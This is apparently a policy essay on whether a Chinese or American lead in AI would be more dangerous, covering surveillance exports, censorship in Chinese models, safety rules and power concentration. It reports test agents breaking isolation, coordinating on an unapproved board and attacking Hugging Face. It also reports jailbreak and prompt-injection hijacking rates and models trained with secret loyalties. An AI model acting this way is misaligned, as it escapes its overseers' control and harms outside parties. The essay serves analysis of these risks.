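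The study also provides little evidence about Xinjiang. Its main analysis leaves out contracts signed by provincial governments, and Xinjiang's provincial government signed almost 40 per cent of the contracts there. All of the study's evidence predates ChatGPT.

Repression also helped the companies that supplied it. Within two years of signing a first police contract after unrest, a company was producing about 49 per cent more software, including products for ordinary businesses. It was also three times as likely to start exporting. This is probably due in part to access to police data, such as street camera footage, which is ideal for training facial recognition. Frontier language models depend much more on computing power, so these results are weak evidence that repression will help China take the lead in those models.

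### Selling surveillance abroad

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,636 surveillance technology deals from 2008 to 2021, collected mostly from company announcements. China was the largest exporter, with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. Relative to a baseline of trade in other advanced products such as robots, China was 47 percentage points more likely than other exporters to sell surveillance AI to any given country.

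China was also 22 percentage points more likely to export surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy, again relative to other advanced products. The equivalent American figure was close to zero. American companies may be less willing to announce sales to unsavoury governments, but leaving the United States out of the comparison hardly changed the results.

The averages in the same study are less alarming.

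| Average number of deals per importing country | Mature democracies | Weak democracies and autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| From all exporters | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| From China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| From the United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

China supplied only about a quarter of the deals that the average weak democracy or autocracy made. Nearly two-thirds came from neither China nor the United States. These shares are rough because deals vary in size and the economists knew the value of only about 5 per cent of them. Still, a ruler who could not buy from China would probably have found another supplier.

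The timing of purchases is a better clue to what buyers wanted. Autocracies and weak democracies imported more Chinese surveillance AI in years of domestic unrest, but not more of other advanced products. Their elections also became less fair and open around the same time. Beraja and colleagues found no such decline in mature democracies that bought the same technology. The pattern fits rulers who were already becoming more repressive and bought surveillance tools as part of that effort. It does not show how much less repressive they would have been without the tools.

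Chinese policy has changed since these data end. The Digital Silk Road, the technology part of China's programme of building infrastructure abroad, began with telecoms networks and undersea cables. DFRLab (2026), a research group that studies digital threats to democracy, reports that since 2023 the Digital Silk Road has moved towards AI diplomacy, technical standards, training and services that run on Chinese platforms. The older figures on cameras and facial recognition are therefore weak evidence of what China would spread if it led in language models.

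### Political censorship in Chinese models

A Chinese language model could also spread the Chinese Communist Party's views to its users. In September 2025 CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading party narratives as American models did. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American AI abroad, and users cannot work out from a ratio alone how often to expect such answers. Still, the basic finding is plausible because Chinese law requires public AI services to follow the party's limits on political speech.

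To study how the censorship works, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, asked a DeepSeek model 646 politically sensitive questions and compared its answers with the reasoning it wrote out beforehand. Sensitive material, including references to government accountability and to citizens organising, often appeared in the reasoning but was missing or reworded in the answer. The most likely explanation is that the model learned the facts from its training data and was later trained to leave them out.

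Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it outside China, which removes some of the censorship but not all. Chinese chatbot services can put a separate filter around a model to block or delete its answers. The download doesn't include this filter, but it does include any habits of censorship that the model learned in training. Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, found signs of such training in a smaller DeepSeek model whose weights are public.

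A company with skilled engineers can remove most of the censorship with more training, but most people who download a model will never try. ChinAI notes that the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek-R1 to remove the censorship and offered the result to its customers. Rager and colleagues found that a model Perplexity had retrained showed little censorship, but some refusals in line with the party's position returned in a compressed copy, of the kind people use to save memory.

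Retraining can also add censorship. A government outside China could take a Chinese or an American open-weight model and train it to avoid subjects that embarrass its own leaders. Such a government would care less about which topics a Chinese model already avoids than about having a capable model it can alter.

These tests measure what the models write, not whether their answers change what people believe about Taiwan or Tiananmen. Any such effect probably depends on how many people use Chinese models and for what. Someone who uses one to fix a spreadsheet may never encounter the censorship.

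### From exported technology to exported authoritarianism

Anthropic says China's exports have already helped autocrats elsewhere stifle dissent, and that Chinese leadership in AI could greatly strengthen repression around the world. Jeffrey Ding, writing in ChinAI, agrees that people should worry about AI surveillance but thinks the second claim goes much too far. He quotes the internet scholars Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller, who see the same "soft-technological determinism" in such warnings as in the old American "Internet Freedom" agenda.

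That agenda assumed that the internet would make closed societies more democratic. In 2000 President Clinton compared China's efforts to control it to nailing Jell-O to the wall. China did control it, by licensing websites, controlling the network's main junctions, making companies liable for what users post and requiring people to register under their real names. Yoo and Mueller argue that if the internet could not turn China into a democracy, a network built to Chinese preferences should not turn other countries into autocracies.

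*Crouching Tiger, Hidden Agenda?* (Mueller and Yoo, 2023) examines a proposal that many people saw as an attempt to extend repression. In 2019 and 2020 the Chinese company Huawei asked a United Nations agency to develop New IP, a new basic protocol for the internet. The *Financial Times* reported that it would include tracking and a command to cut off a user's communications. Other governments objected and the proposal failed. Mueller and Yoo consider it just as plausible that Huawei and Beijing wanted an economic advantage, since China could already censor and monitor its own internet effectively.

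AI differs from the internet in whom it helps, which weakens this comparison. The internet mostly carries messages, so it helps protesters organise as well as helping the police listen. A facial-recognition system helps whoever runs it, and an AI agent could go further by deciding whom to investigate and drafting the orders. The protest study suggests that such tools can strengthen the police relative to protesters, at least in China, where the police also have the cameras and records the tools need.

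Even so, someone has to want to use the tools this way. *The Beijing Effect*, an article on the Digital Silk Road, argues that governments in emerging economies actively seek Chinese infrastructure and copy Chinese data rules for their own reasons, including economic development and control over data within their borders. ARTICLE 19 (2024), a group that campaigns for free expression, puts more weight on China's actions and treats the Digital Silk Road as a platform for spreading China's model of digital authoritarianism. Both could be true of the same contract, since a ministry may ask for a system to catch thieves, receive one that can also track journalists, and realize it can be used that way only when protests break out.

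Yoo and Mueller's objection is therefore strong against the claim that Chinese technology turns democracies into autocracies, but weaker against the narrower claim that the technology helps rulers who already lean towards repression. Weak democracies are the hardest cases to judge, because a leader who would have compromised with protesters might not bother if suppressing them became easy. The export study puts weak democracies and autocracies in a single group, so it can't show how often this happens.

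China may also gain leverage over countries that use its technology. Carrozza (2025) writes in *Discourse and Norms along China's Digital Silk Road* that the programme makes developing countries dependent on Chinese technology. A government that runs its services on a Chinese platform may hesitate to criticise Beijing, whether or not it spies on its own people.

### How much depends on the lead?

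A lead in AI would add surprisingly little to the Chinese government's ability to repress people inside China. The police in Xinjiang and the departments in the protest study used technology from the 2010s, and today's Chinese language models are already good at reading and sorting text.

A shortage of computing power would not prevent mass surveillance of this kind either. Suppose the state wanted a model to read 10,000 tokens a day, or about 7,500 English words, for each of China's 1.4 billion people. A small model that uses 10 billion parameters per token needs roughly 20 billion calculations for each token, or 2.8 × 10²³ a day for the whole population. An Nvidia H100 chip running at 30 per cent of its peak speed can do about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ calculations a day, so the job would take around 11,000 chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's Horinger data centre alone has computing power equivalent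 to about seven times that many H100s. A model four times as large would need a little over half of that site's capacity.

This leaves out the work of collecting messages and transcribing calls, and the harder problem of mistakes. If the model wrongly flagged one person in a thousand each day, the police would have 1.4 million false leads a day. They would need a huge number of officers to check them, or they could detain people without checking, as the authorities in Xinjiang often seem to have done. A better model would make fewer mistakes and could do more of the checking itself. Frontier AI could matter most to a police state for this reason, but a country six months behind would get the same improvement six months later.

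Exiled activists and foreign newspapers are harder targets for Chinese agencies than people in China, because they use phones and software that Western companies protect, increasingly with AI. If the agencies had a better model than those companies, they could find a flaw and break in before the companies fixed it. They need that advantage much less against a citizen in Urumqi, whose phone company answers to the state.

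China's exports of surveillance AI depend only partly on leading in AI overall. China became the largest seller while American labs had the best general models, because its companies offered products that police forces wanted. Cheap, adequate language models could spread in the same way. If the United States kept Chinese labs a year or two behind, it would probably delay the most capable tools of repression by about that long, but the police in Xinjiang would still have the tools they have now.

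## Would AI be less safe if Chinese developers led?

A Chinese lead could also cause harm that the Chinese government does not intend. Criminals might misuse a Chinese model, or its developers might lose control of it. A model's record on one of these risks is weak evidence about the other. For example, a model that refuses criminal requests may still escape its test environment. Most comparisons of Chinese and American models concern misuse, which is far easier to measure than loss of control.

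### How Chinese models respond to harmful requests

Anthropic counted 13 top Chinese labs, of which three had published safety results by 2025. None of those three disclosed tests of whether their models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The count measures openness more than safety, since a lab can test a model without publishing the results. But when a lab withholds its results, outsiders have to run their own tests.

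CAISI did so in the same September 2025 study that looked at party narratives. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and open-weight gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. Part of the work used a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets a model to ignore its safety training. DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, went along with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests and the American models with 8 per cent, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is CAISI's parent agency.)

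The 94 per cent figure measures how often R1-0528 answers malicious requests when someone tries to get round its refusals, not how often it does so in ordinary use. The two rates can differ greatly. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found that DeepSeek's newer V4 Pro refused every harmful request they made directly but almost none when they attacked its safeguards. CAISI's results also leave out any filters in DeepSeek's own service, because CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on its own computers (TechRepublic, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*).

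Blocking all but 8 per cent of attacks is not a strong defence by itself either. If an attacker reworded a request ten times, and each version had an independent 8 per cent chance of working, at least one would work 57 per cent of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and a company that runs its own service can notice repeated attempts and close the account.

CAISI also tested agents, AI systems that carry out tasks using software such as email or a web browser. An attacker can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in material it will read. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on American models. In CAISI's simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. Hijacking harms the person using the agent, who may have done nothing wrong.

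Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced these results with the claim that "American AI dominates". The only American models CAISI tested were from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the 8 per cent figure does not describe the whole American industry.

However, a Chinese organisation has reached a similar view of those two companies. Concordia AI, which works on AI safety with Chinese institutions, gives models from many developers risk scores based on their dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* reports consistently low risk scores for the GPT and Claude families. Scores for DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba's Qwen rose early and then fell. Grok, from the American company xAI, had a sharp rise in its risk score for loss of control.

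Evidence on newer Chinese models is patchier. Anthropic cites an independent assessment from April 2026 in which Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 failed to refuse CBRN-related requests far more often than American frontier models did. Its summary gives no rates, and Anthropic competes with Moonshot.

CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute ran the July 2026 assessment that found Kimi K3 well behind American models on cyber tasks. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. The testers had switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure those models' full ability, so the assessment is useful for comparing abilities but does not show whether Kimi K3's safeguards are worse than American ones.

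| Test | Kimi K3 | Most capable American models |
|---|---|---|
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | 17 steps | 28.5 steps |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 and 7, for the two best |
| Software flaws, out of 41, that the model used to run any code it liked | 0 | 20 on average |

Kimi K3 can sometimes take over a small, poorly defended network if someone directs it and gives it a way in. The test used a simulated network with no active defenders, so a real company would usually be a harder target. Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights within days of the test.

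### Why open weights make safeguards removable

A company that keeps its model closed can screen what users send and what the model returns, and ban customers who abuse it. As with censorship, a downloaded copy keeps only the behavior that the model learned in training. That includes refusing harmful requests, but anyone with the file can train the refusals away with examples in which the model complies, using a tiny fraction of the computing power of the original training. The developer cannot repair or recall copies already downloaded.

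People misuse closed models too. In November 2025 Anthropic accused Beijing of using Claude to automate parts of an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, according to Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026). But Anthropic could look for suspicious use because it was running the model. If the spies had run an open-weight model on their own computers, its developer could not have monitored how they used it.

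The size of this danger depends on who leads. When a Chinese lab publishes a model today, American companies have usually had a better one for months, which defenders can use to find and fix software flaws before attackers get the published model. If Chinese labs took the lead and kept publishing their best models, attackers everywhere would get the newest abilities on the same day as defenders.

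Chinese developers might not keep publishing their models' weights if they led. So far Beijing has allowed it, and Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers that officials did not consider the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. In a July 2026 speech in Shanghai, President Xi Jinping urged his audience to encourage open source but also warned about AI's rapid advance, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). Beijing would still gain from open weights if China led, for example through the spread of Chinese technical standards in poorer countries. Even so, Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* expects that the government may introduce graded rules for open-weight models.

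The labs are also divided over open release. *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*, published in The Strategist, reports that Moonshot technicians said their research team preferred open release, while the marketing team wanted the higher revenue of a closed model. The marketing team's case would be stronger at a company with the best model, since customers couldn't get a better one elsewhere.

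Some Chinese companies have become more careful. In the autumn of 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported that Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in stages, that Moonshot had curbed Kimi's use for cyberattacks and that ByteDance had set up a safety department. It also covered new Chinese export controls on AI, which it said were unlikely to end open-weight releases.

### What Chinese rules cover

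China has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023. Before a company offers a model to the Chinese public, it must complete a filing and registration process that Concordia AI's *2024 in Review* compares to licensing. This gives officials a power over new releases that American regulators have so far lacked. However, Chinese officials test mainly for forbidden content, discrimination and other domestic concerns.

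The rules also exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public. A Chinese lab could use thousands of powerful agents for its own research without filing anything. If loss of control begins inside a lab, before a model is released, the registration process will probably miss it.

Chinese officials deal with loss of control mostly through guidance. In September 2025 TC260, China's most influential AI standards body, issued the second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework. According to Sheehan and Singer's *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025), it reflects growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models, alongside the party's usual attention to what information people can read. A third version followed a year later. TC260 has also published a 90-page report on AI agents. According to Concordia AI's *China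 bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, the report concentrates on data leaks and unauthorised use of tools but also includes limits on autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

None of this requires a developer to prove that it can control a model. The revised Cybersecurity Law mentions AI safety, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* finds that the added article places no new binding duties on developers. In a November 2025 report, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government think tank, accepted that loss of control is a real risk but ranked it as a medium-to-low priority. The report, summarised in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, also found that most coding models lacked adequate safeguards against cyber misuse. CAICT runs safety assessments and invites companies to register for them, according to ChinAI's *CAICT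 launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

In December 2024, DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies signed safety commitments similar to international ones, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (AI Frontiers, 2025) notes that DeepSeek did not join the second round. No Chinese company had fulfilled the pledges it made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, although compliance was patchy in other countries too.

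The most developed Chinese safety effort comes from Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed institute. The lab and Concordia AI wrote a framework that sets "red lines" at which a developer should stop building or using a model. The lab tests models for deception, self-replication, uncontrolled AI research and help with weapons. No model crossed a red line in the first round of tests, in 2025. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) updates this work. The lab's methods are relevant to loss of control, but DeepSeek and Moonshot do not have to use them.

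Official Chinese praise for "AI safety" can also mislead foreign readers, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) objects that the Communist Party puts its political goals at the centre of AI safety. Officials may count it as a safety success when a lab keeps its model from discussing Tiananmen, but this does not make the model easier to control.

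### Would the party stop an AI that it could not control?

Some people think the Chinese system has a safety advantage because the party's first priority is to stay in power. An AI that nobody controlled would be a rival power inside the country, so the party would want to stop it and could act without waiting for a court or a vote. The political scientist Victor Shih has made an argument of this kind. Because it relies on the party's attachment to power rather than its good intentions, the argument is most persuasive to people who think badly of the party.

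Beijing has sacrificed profitable businesses for the sake of control. In November 2020, regulators halted the stock market debut of Ant Group, a payments company, two days before trading was due to start. In July 2021, the government banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects, which destroyed most of the tutoring industry.

The Chinese government routinely censors video games in the name of public morals, but it has not treated frontier AI that way. In September 2026 the American commentator Richard Hanania asked why, given that censorship, it was not already trying to slow AI research.

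One answer is that Chinese officials have not considered loss of control urgent, as CAICT's ranking suggests. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, officials first suspected American hype. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* describes a later shift towards concern that powerful agents could endanger China itself. By September a Chinese AI regulator was publicly warning about loss of control.

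Another likely reason is that China is behind the United States. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) describe a cycle since 2017 in which Beijing has tended to tighten its rules when leaders thought China was technologically and economically strong, and loosen them to encourage growth when they thought it was weak. If that pattern holds, a lead would make Beijing more willing to restrain its labs than it is now.

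The Chinese government's statements about AI safety may or may not be sincere. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*, Ding Xuexiang, one of China's seven top leaders, said at Davos in 2025 that a driver without working brakes cannot accelerate with confidence, and promised that China would not compete recklessly. But Melanie Hart, a former State Department official, told reporters that Beijing had used earlier safety talks mainly to gather information about the United States and had often sent diplomats without technical knowledge.

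Even if China's leaders wanted to stop a dangerous AI, they might not hear about it in time, as the early weeks of Covid-19 suggest. On 30 December 2019 Li Wenliang, a doctor in Wuhan, privately warned colleagues about patients with an illness like SARS. Four days later the police made him sign a statement that he had spread false comments. After the SARS outbreak of 2003, China had built a national reporting system so that hospitals could alert Beijing directly, but Wuhan's hospitals deferred to local health officials, who held back cases. Beijing was slow to learn of the danger, then responded forcefully by sealing off the city on 23 January.

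An engineer who caught a model deceiving its testers could face a similar problem. The company would have a product to protect, and the city government might have a national champion. The engineer would have to persuade them or reach someone in Beijing who wanted to know, and going to the press would be dangerous. American employees face pressure too, but they can resign and discuss their concerns on television, as Jacob Coxon of Anthropic did in September 2026. A three-week delay might not matter if the model were still confined to the lab, but it could matter a great deal if the model were copying itself to other computers.

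The party's desire for control could also make it less cautious. If the party came to rely on an AI system to watch its own officials, it might hesitate to switch that system off when problems first appeared.

Chinese officials responded within weeks to risks from a more ordinary agent. In March 2026, as Chinese users rushed to install the popular agent OpenClaw, the national cybersecurity response team warned that hidden instructions on web pages could make it leak data. A week later, the Ministry of State Security issued the "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", which warned that the agent could spread misinformation, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Anyone could observe these risks, though, and a problem inside a private lab would be much harder for officials to see.

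### The American incidents of 2026

American companies have also had serious failures of control. In 2026, agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta reached real outside systems without authorisation. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models did best in CAISI's misuse tests, so training a model to refuse criminals evidently does not prevent such failures.

The best-known case began in July, when OpenAI was testing the cyber skills of about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR's investigation found that they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved board. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face made the attack public, OpenAI realised that its own agents were probably responsible.

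OpenAI could still contain the agents once it understood what had happened, so the loss of control was not permanent. But it happened at one of the world's best-funded labs, during a test of the same abilities the agents used.

Chinese labs could have had similar incidents without the public learning of them. People know about the Hugging Face attack because the victim disclosed it, the developer published a report and outsiders investigated. Chinese labs publish less about their tests, and their staff take a greater risk by speaking out. A foreign victim could report an attack but might not know whose agent was behind it. Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI identified the agents as its own.

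Chinese agents may also have caused fewer incidents because they are less capable. Kimi K3 did not fully exploit any of the 41 flaws in CAISI's test, and Chinese labs have less computing power to run large numbers of agents. Outsiders cannot distinguish fewer incidents from less reporting, so they cannot judge from the visible record which country's labs control their systems better.

Outside assessments are not very reassuring about either country. In July 2026 seven reviewers graded nine AI companies for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risk. The companies did worst on existential safety, which includes preventing a very capable system from escaping human control, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer the institute's survey, and neither did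 xAI or the French company Mistral. Concordia AI concluded in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving across frontier models but that safety against loss of control had stagnated.

### A Chinese developer at the frontier

If a Chinese lab took the lead without changing its practices, its model would probably be easier to misuse than an American one, and the public would know less about how the lab had tested it. The risk of misuse would be easier to reduce than the lack of public information. Training a model to resist jailbreaks costs little compared with building it, and Beijing could require such training through the registration process it already uses to control political content. The requirement would do much less for models whose weights anyone can download and retrain.

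Chinese labs' current habits don't reliably predict whether a leading Chinese lab would lose control of its system. Because Chinese labs have been behind, they could study American failures before building equally capable agents. A leading lab would encounter new failures first. It would need thorough internal testing, staff who could report bad news and managers willing to stop a valuable project. Chinese rules do not yet guarantee any of these, and OpenAI's experience in July shows how easily a leading lab can miss what its own agents are doing.

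If a developer could not shut down an AI system, secrecy would make the failure more dangerous in China, because other labs would be slower to learn of it and protect themselves. But a confident Chinese government might impose a halt more readily than the US government would. Neither government has faced such a failure.

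## Is the danger particular to China, or would any country with a lead pose it?

Chinese repression and weak safety practice are reasons to prefer an American lead only if the United States would do better with the same power. Some people think it would, because voters, judges and journalists can restrain an American government. Others fear anyone who controls an AI system that powerful, elected or not. A third group expects that nobody would control it, so it would hardly matter which country built it first.

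### The entente strategy

The best-known plan for a democratic lead is the "entente strategy" that Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, even a temporary one, and use it to set terms for everyone else. The coalition would secure its chip supply, build up its AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking machines.

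The coalition would then have military superiority as a stick, and it would offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that support its efforts to promote democracy. As more countries accepted, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until even they were better off giving up the competition. Amodei hopes for an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

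Amodei sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy, and he thinks better surveillance and propaganda may help autocrats. But he argues that if democracies were ahead, they could offer people in closed countries information and AI services that their governments could not block. He imagines every dissident carrying an AI adviser as skilled as Srđa Popović, who helped topple Slobodan Milošević in Serbia.

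This forecast is hopeful, and Amodei himself recalls that similar ones have done badly. In the 1990s many people expected liberal democracy to triumph, and American policymakers later expected trade to liberalise China. He accepts that his plan might fail too.

He compares the carrot to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. But India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a reactor supplied by Canada that used American heavy water. A coalition that shared powerful AI would face the same problem with any partner that later changed sides.

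It is also unclear what the coalition would do if China refused the bargain. Gwern, in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, asks what use it is to beat a rival by a year or two and then stand by while it catches up. The alternative is to use the lead to stop China by force or threats, which is roughly what Americans fear China would do to them. Mateusz, in *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* (2025), written for the research group Convergence Analysis, credits Amodei with being more specific than most advocates of racing. But he doubts that even great superiority would let America impose its values at an acceptable cost. He cites Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq as wars in which a much stronger United States failed to get the government it wanted. (Iraq is arguable, since Saddam Hussein's regime did fall.)

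Mateusz also identifies a separate claim that advocates of racing usually take for granted, that it would be good for the United States to gain a decisive advantage first. The usual defence is that American institutions can correct mistakes. Reporters can expose a reckless project, courts can stop an unlawful one, and voters can replace the government that started it. These checks are much weaker in China, or absent.

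### What a party-led future might lose

Another argument for a democratic lead concerns the very long run. Its proponents mainly fear that moral progress would stop if the Chinese Communist Party controlled the most powerful AI for centuries, even if the party avoided disaster and kept people prosperous. Daily life might become freer than it is now, because a government that nobody could overthrow would have less to fear from critics. However, authoritarian governments have rarely relaxed in this way, even when they were secure.

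Most past societies accepted practices that now look terrible, such as slavery, and present societies probably do too. People discover such mistakes partly by defending unpopular ideas. In about 1785 the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote an argument against punishing homosexuality, but he did not dare publish it, even though England was fairly free for its time, and it first appeared in print in 1978. Under a government that could read everything he wrote, Bentham might never have written the argument down.

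If many more people will live in the future than have lived so far, the loss from missing such ideas could be enormous, even if nobody suffered as Uyghurs do now. Someone who accepts this might place very little value on a comfortable party-led future, while someone who cares mainly about income, health and safety might think it nearly as good as an American-led one.

One objection is that Chinese leaders have changed course drastically before. Within a few years of Mao's death in 1976, Deng Xiaoping had begun market reforms. Taiwan's democracy also suggests that the obstacle is the party's system of government and not Chinese culture. But Deng's reforms were possible only after Mao died. If a ruler could build his preferences into the AI systems that ran the police and selected officials, his successors might find it much harder to change anything.

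The argument therefore depends on AI making a government's values permanent, and an American winner could do that too. A president or a company could train the world's dominant AI to treat current American opinion on some moral question as settled. Americans would probably have a better chance of objecting than Chinese citizens would, at least at first.

### How elected leaders could seize power

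Anthropic's argument that AI could replace human enforcers also applies to democracies. On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers hesitated, while protesters and parliamentary staff got in their way. Within hours, 190 lawmakers had reached the chamber and voted to cancel the decree. If Yoon had commanded armed drones that obeyed without hesitation, the lawmakers might not have got in.

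In the interview *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* (Wiblin, 2025), Davidson describes several ways a small group could use AI to seize power. Plotters could subvert an existing army that depended on AI. A private group could build its own AI-controlled force. An elected leader could use AI to dismantle checks and balances.

That last route is an extreme form of what political scientists call democratic backsliding. Viktor Orbán's party won Hungary's election in 2010, adopted a new constitution the next year, and gradually brought the courts and much of the press under its allies' control. It needed many loyal officials to do this. A leader with capable AI could use it to replace reluctant civil servants instead of persuading them, and might finish taking control before the next election.

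Davidson also worries about secret loyalties. An executive or engineer at an AI company could train a model to serve one person while it appeared to serve everyone. If the army and the ministries then adopted the model, that person would have influence in all of them. The loyalty would be hard to detect because the model could behave normally until it had an important chance to serve that person.

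The plotters might lose control as well. In a discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one contributor argues that people attempting such a coup would make it very easy for a misaligned system, one with aims its makers did not intend, to take power for itself. They would have to trust the AI to do the work, and could not easily use other people to check it.

Courts and elections do restrain American governments, but often slowly. In 2006 a secret court began approving the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. The public learned the details only in 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor, fled abroad and leaked them. An appeals court found the programme unlawful in 2015, and Congress ended it that year, nine years after the secret court first approved it.

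A lead of a year or two could begin and end within a single presidential term. An American lead could in practice be a lead for one president and one or two companies, and voters might have no chance to replace that president until the lead had ended.

### Amodei's warning about his own side

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei argues that a government with sole control of very powerful AI could dominate every other country. He wrote the essay to jar people and provoke a public debate, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

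He ranks the groups that might misuse AI to seize power by how worried he is about each:

1. The Chinese Communist Party, because China combines strong AI with an autocratic government and a surveillance state.
2. Democracies with competitive AI, because a small number of people could use it to get round the safeguards that keep armies and intelligence agencies from turning on citizens.
3. Other undemocratic countries with large data centres, whose governments could seize the machines and the AI running on them.
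4. AI companies, which control the models and have influence over a huge number of users.

Amodei notes that safeguards are already eroding in some democracies, though he doesn't name them. He particularly fears that a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He still wants to arm democracies with AI, because he sees no other way to resist autocracies. But he thinks democracies should use it for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their adversaries.

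Under this rule, he would completely forbid mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home. He considers autonomous weapons and AI-assisted strategy harder cases, because democracies have legitimate uses for them. He also thinks American law leaves gaps. For example, the Constitution would probably not stop the government from recording every conversation in public places. The government used to lack the staff to listen to them all, but AI could transcribe the recordings and work out each citizen's loyalties.

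Amodei suggests new civil liberties laws, perhaps a constitutional amendment, and oversight by branches other than the executive. But the government would have to accept these limits while it believed it was in a race it had to win. Governments can easily postpone restrictions in an emergency, even ones that seem reasonable in peacetime, and advocates of racing describe the whole period as an emergency.

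The magazine Current Affairs objects that Amodei divides the world into good democracies and bad autocracies while helping arm the American military under a president who had just invaded another country. The Decoder reports that critics also point to Anthropic's $200 million Pentagon contract and its partnership with Palantir, a data company that helps the US immigration service track migrants. Anthropic would gain customers from a policy of arming democracies with AI, though Amodei's warning about democracies goes against that interest.

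He admits that it is awkward for the head of an AI company to say how dangerous AI companies are. He puts them last mainly because they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure. This reasoning is sensible if a company would have to seize power openly with its own police and army, but less convincing if someone at the company could give a model secret loyalties and wait for the government to install it.

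If both had equal power, the Chinese government would currently be more dangerous than the American one, because fewer people and institutions could stop it. But AI could weaken the checks on the American government, and a race would give a president reasons to weaken them further. Mateusz also lists concentrated power among the dangers of racing, because the creators of a decisive AI and their government could become a small ruling class and undermine the democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

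AI could enable repression even if no country wins the AI race. Amodei warns that several powers with strong AI, none able to defeat the others, might each use it to repress their own people, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

### Tegmark's "suicide race"

These arguments assume that somebody controls the system. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, rejects that assumption. In *The Hopium Wars* (Tegmark, 2024), a reply to the entente strategy, he argues that developers are closer to building human-level AI than to knowing how to control it. He also argues that if the West races, China will almost certainly race too, and both will cut corners on safety.

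He distinguishes an arms race, in which the winner ends up better off than the loser, from a "suicide race", in which both sides lose if either finishes, because the AI takes power from whoever built it. If so, asking whether a Chinese or an American lead is safer would be pointless.

Tegmark proposes that both countries pursue "tool AI" instead, meaning AI that people can control and that helps them with specific goals. Each government would set safety standards, as it does for medicines and aircraft, and developers would have to show with numerical evidence that they met them. He gives the example of jet engines, whose failure rate is below 0.0001 per cent per hour. He thinks neither government needs a treaty to start, since neither would gain by letting its own companies build something that could overthrow it. Once both had standards, they could press other countries to adopt them.

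Several readers agreed with Tegmark's criticism of the entente but not with his alternative. He defines tool AI as controllable, so one reader complained that the proposal amounts to telling people to build AI safely. Another pointed out that a harmless assistant could help someone build a dangerous system. Enforcement would also become harder as chips and algorithms improved. If an ordinary computer could eventually run a dangerous system, governments would have to watch far more than a few large data centres.

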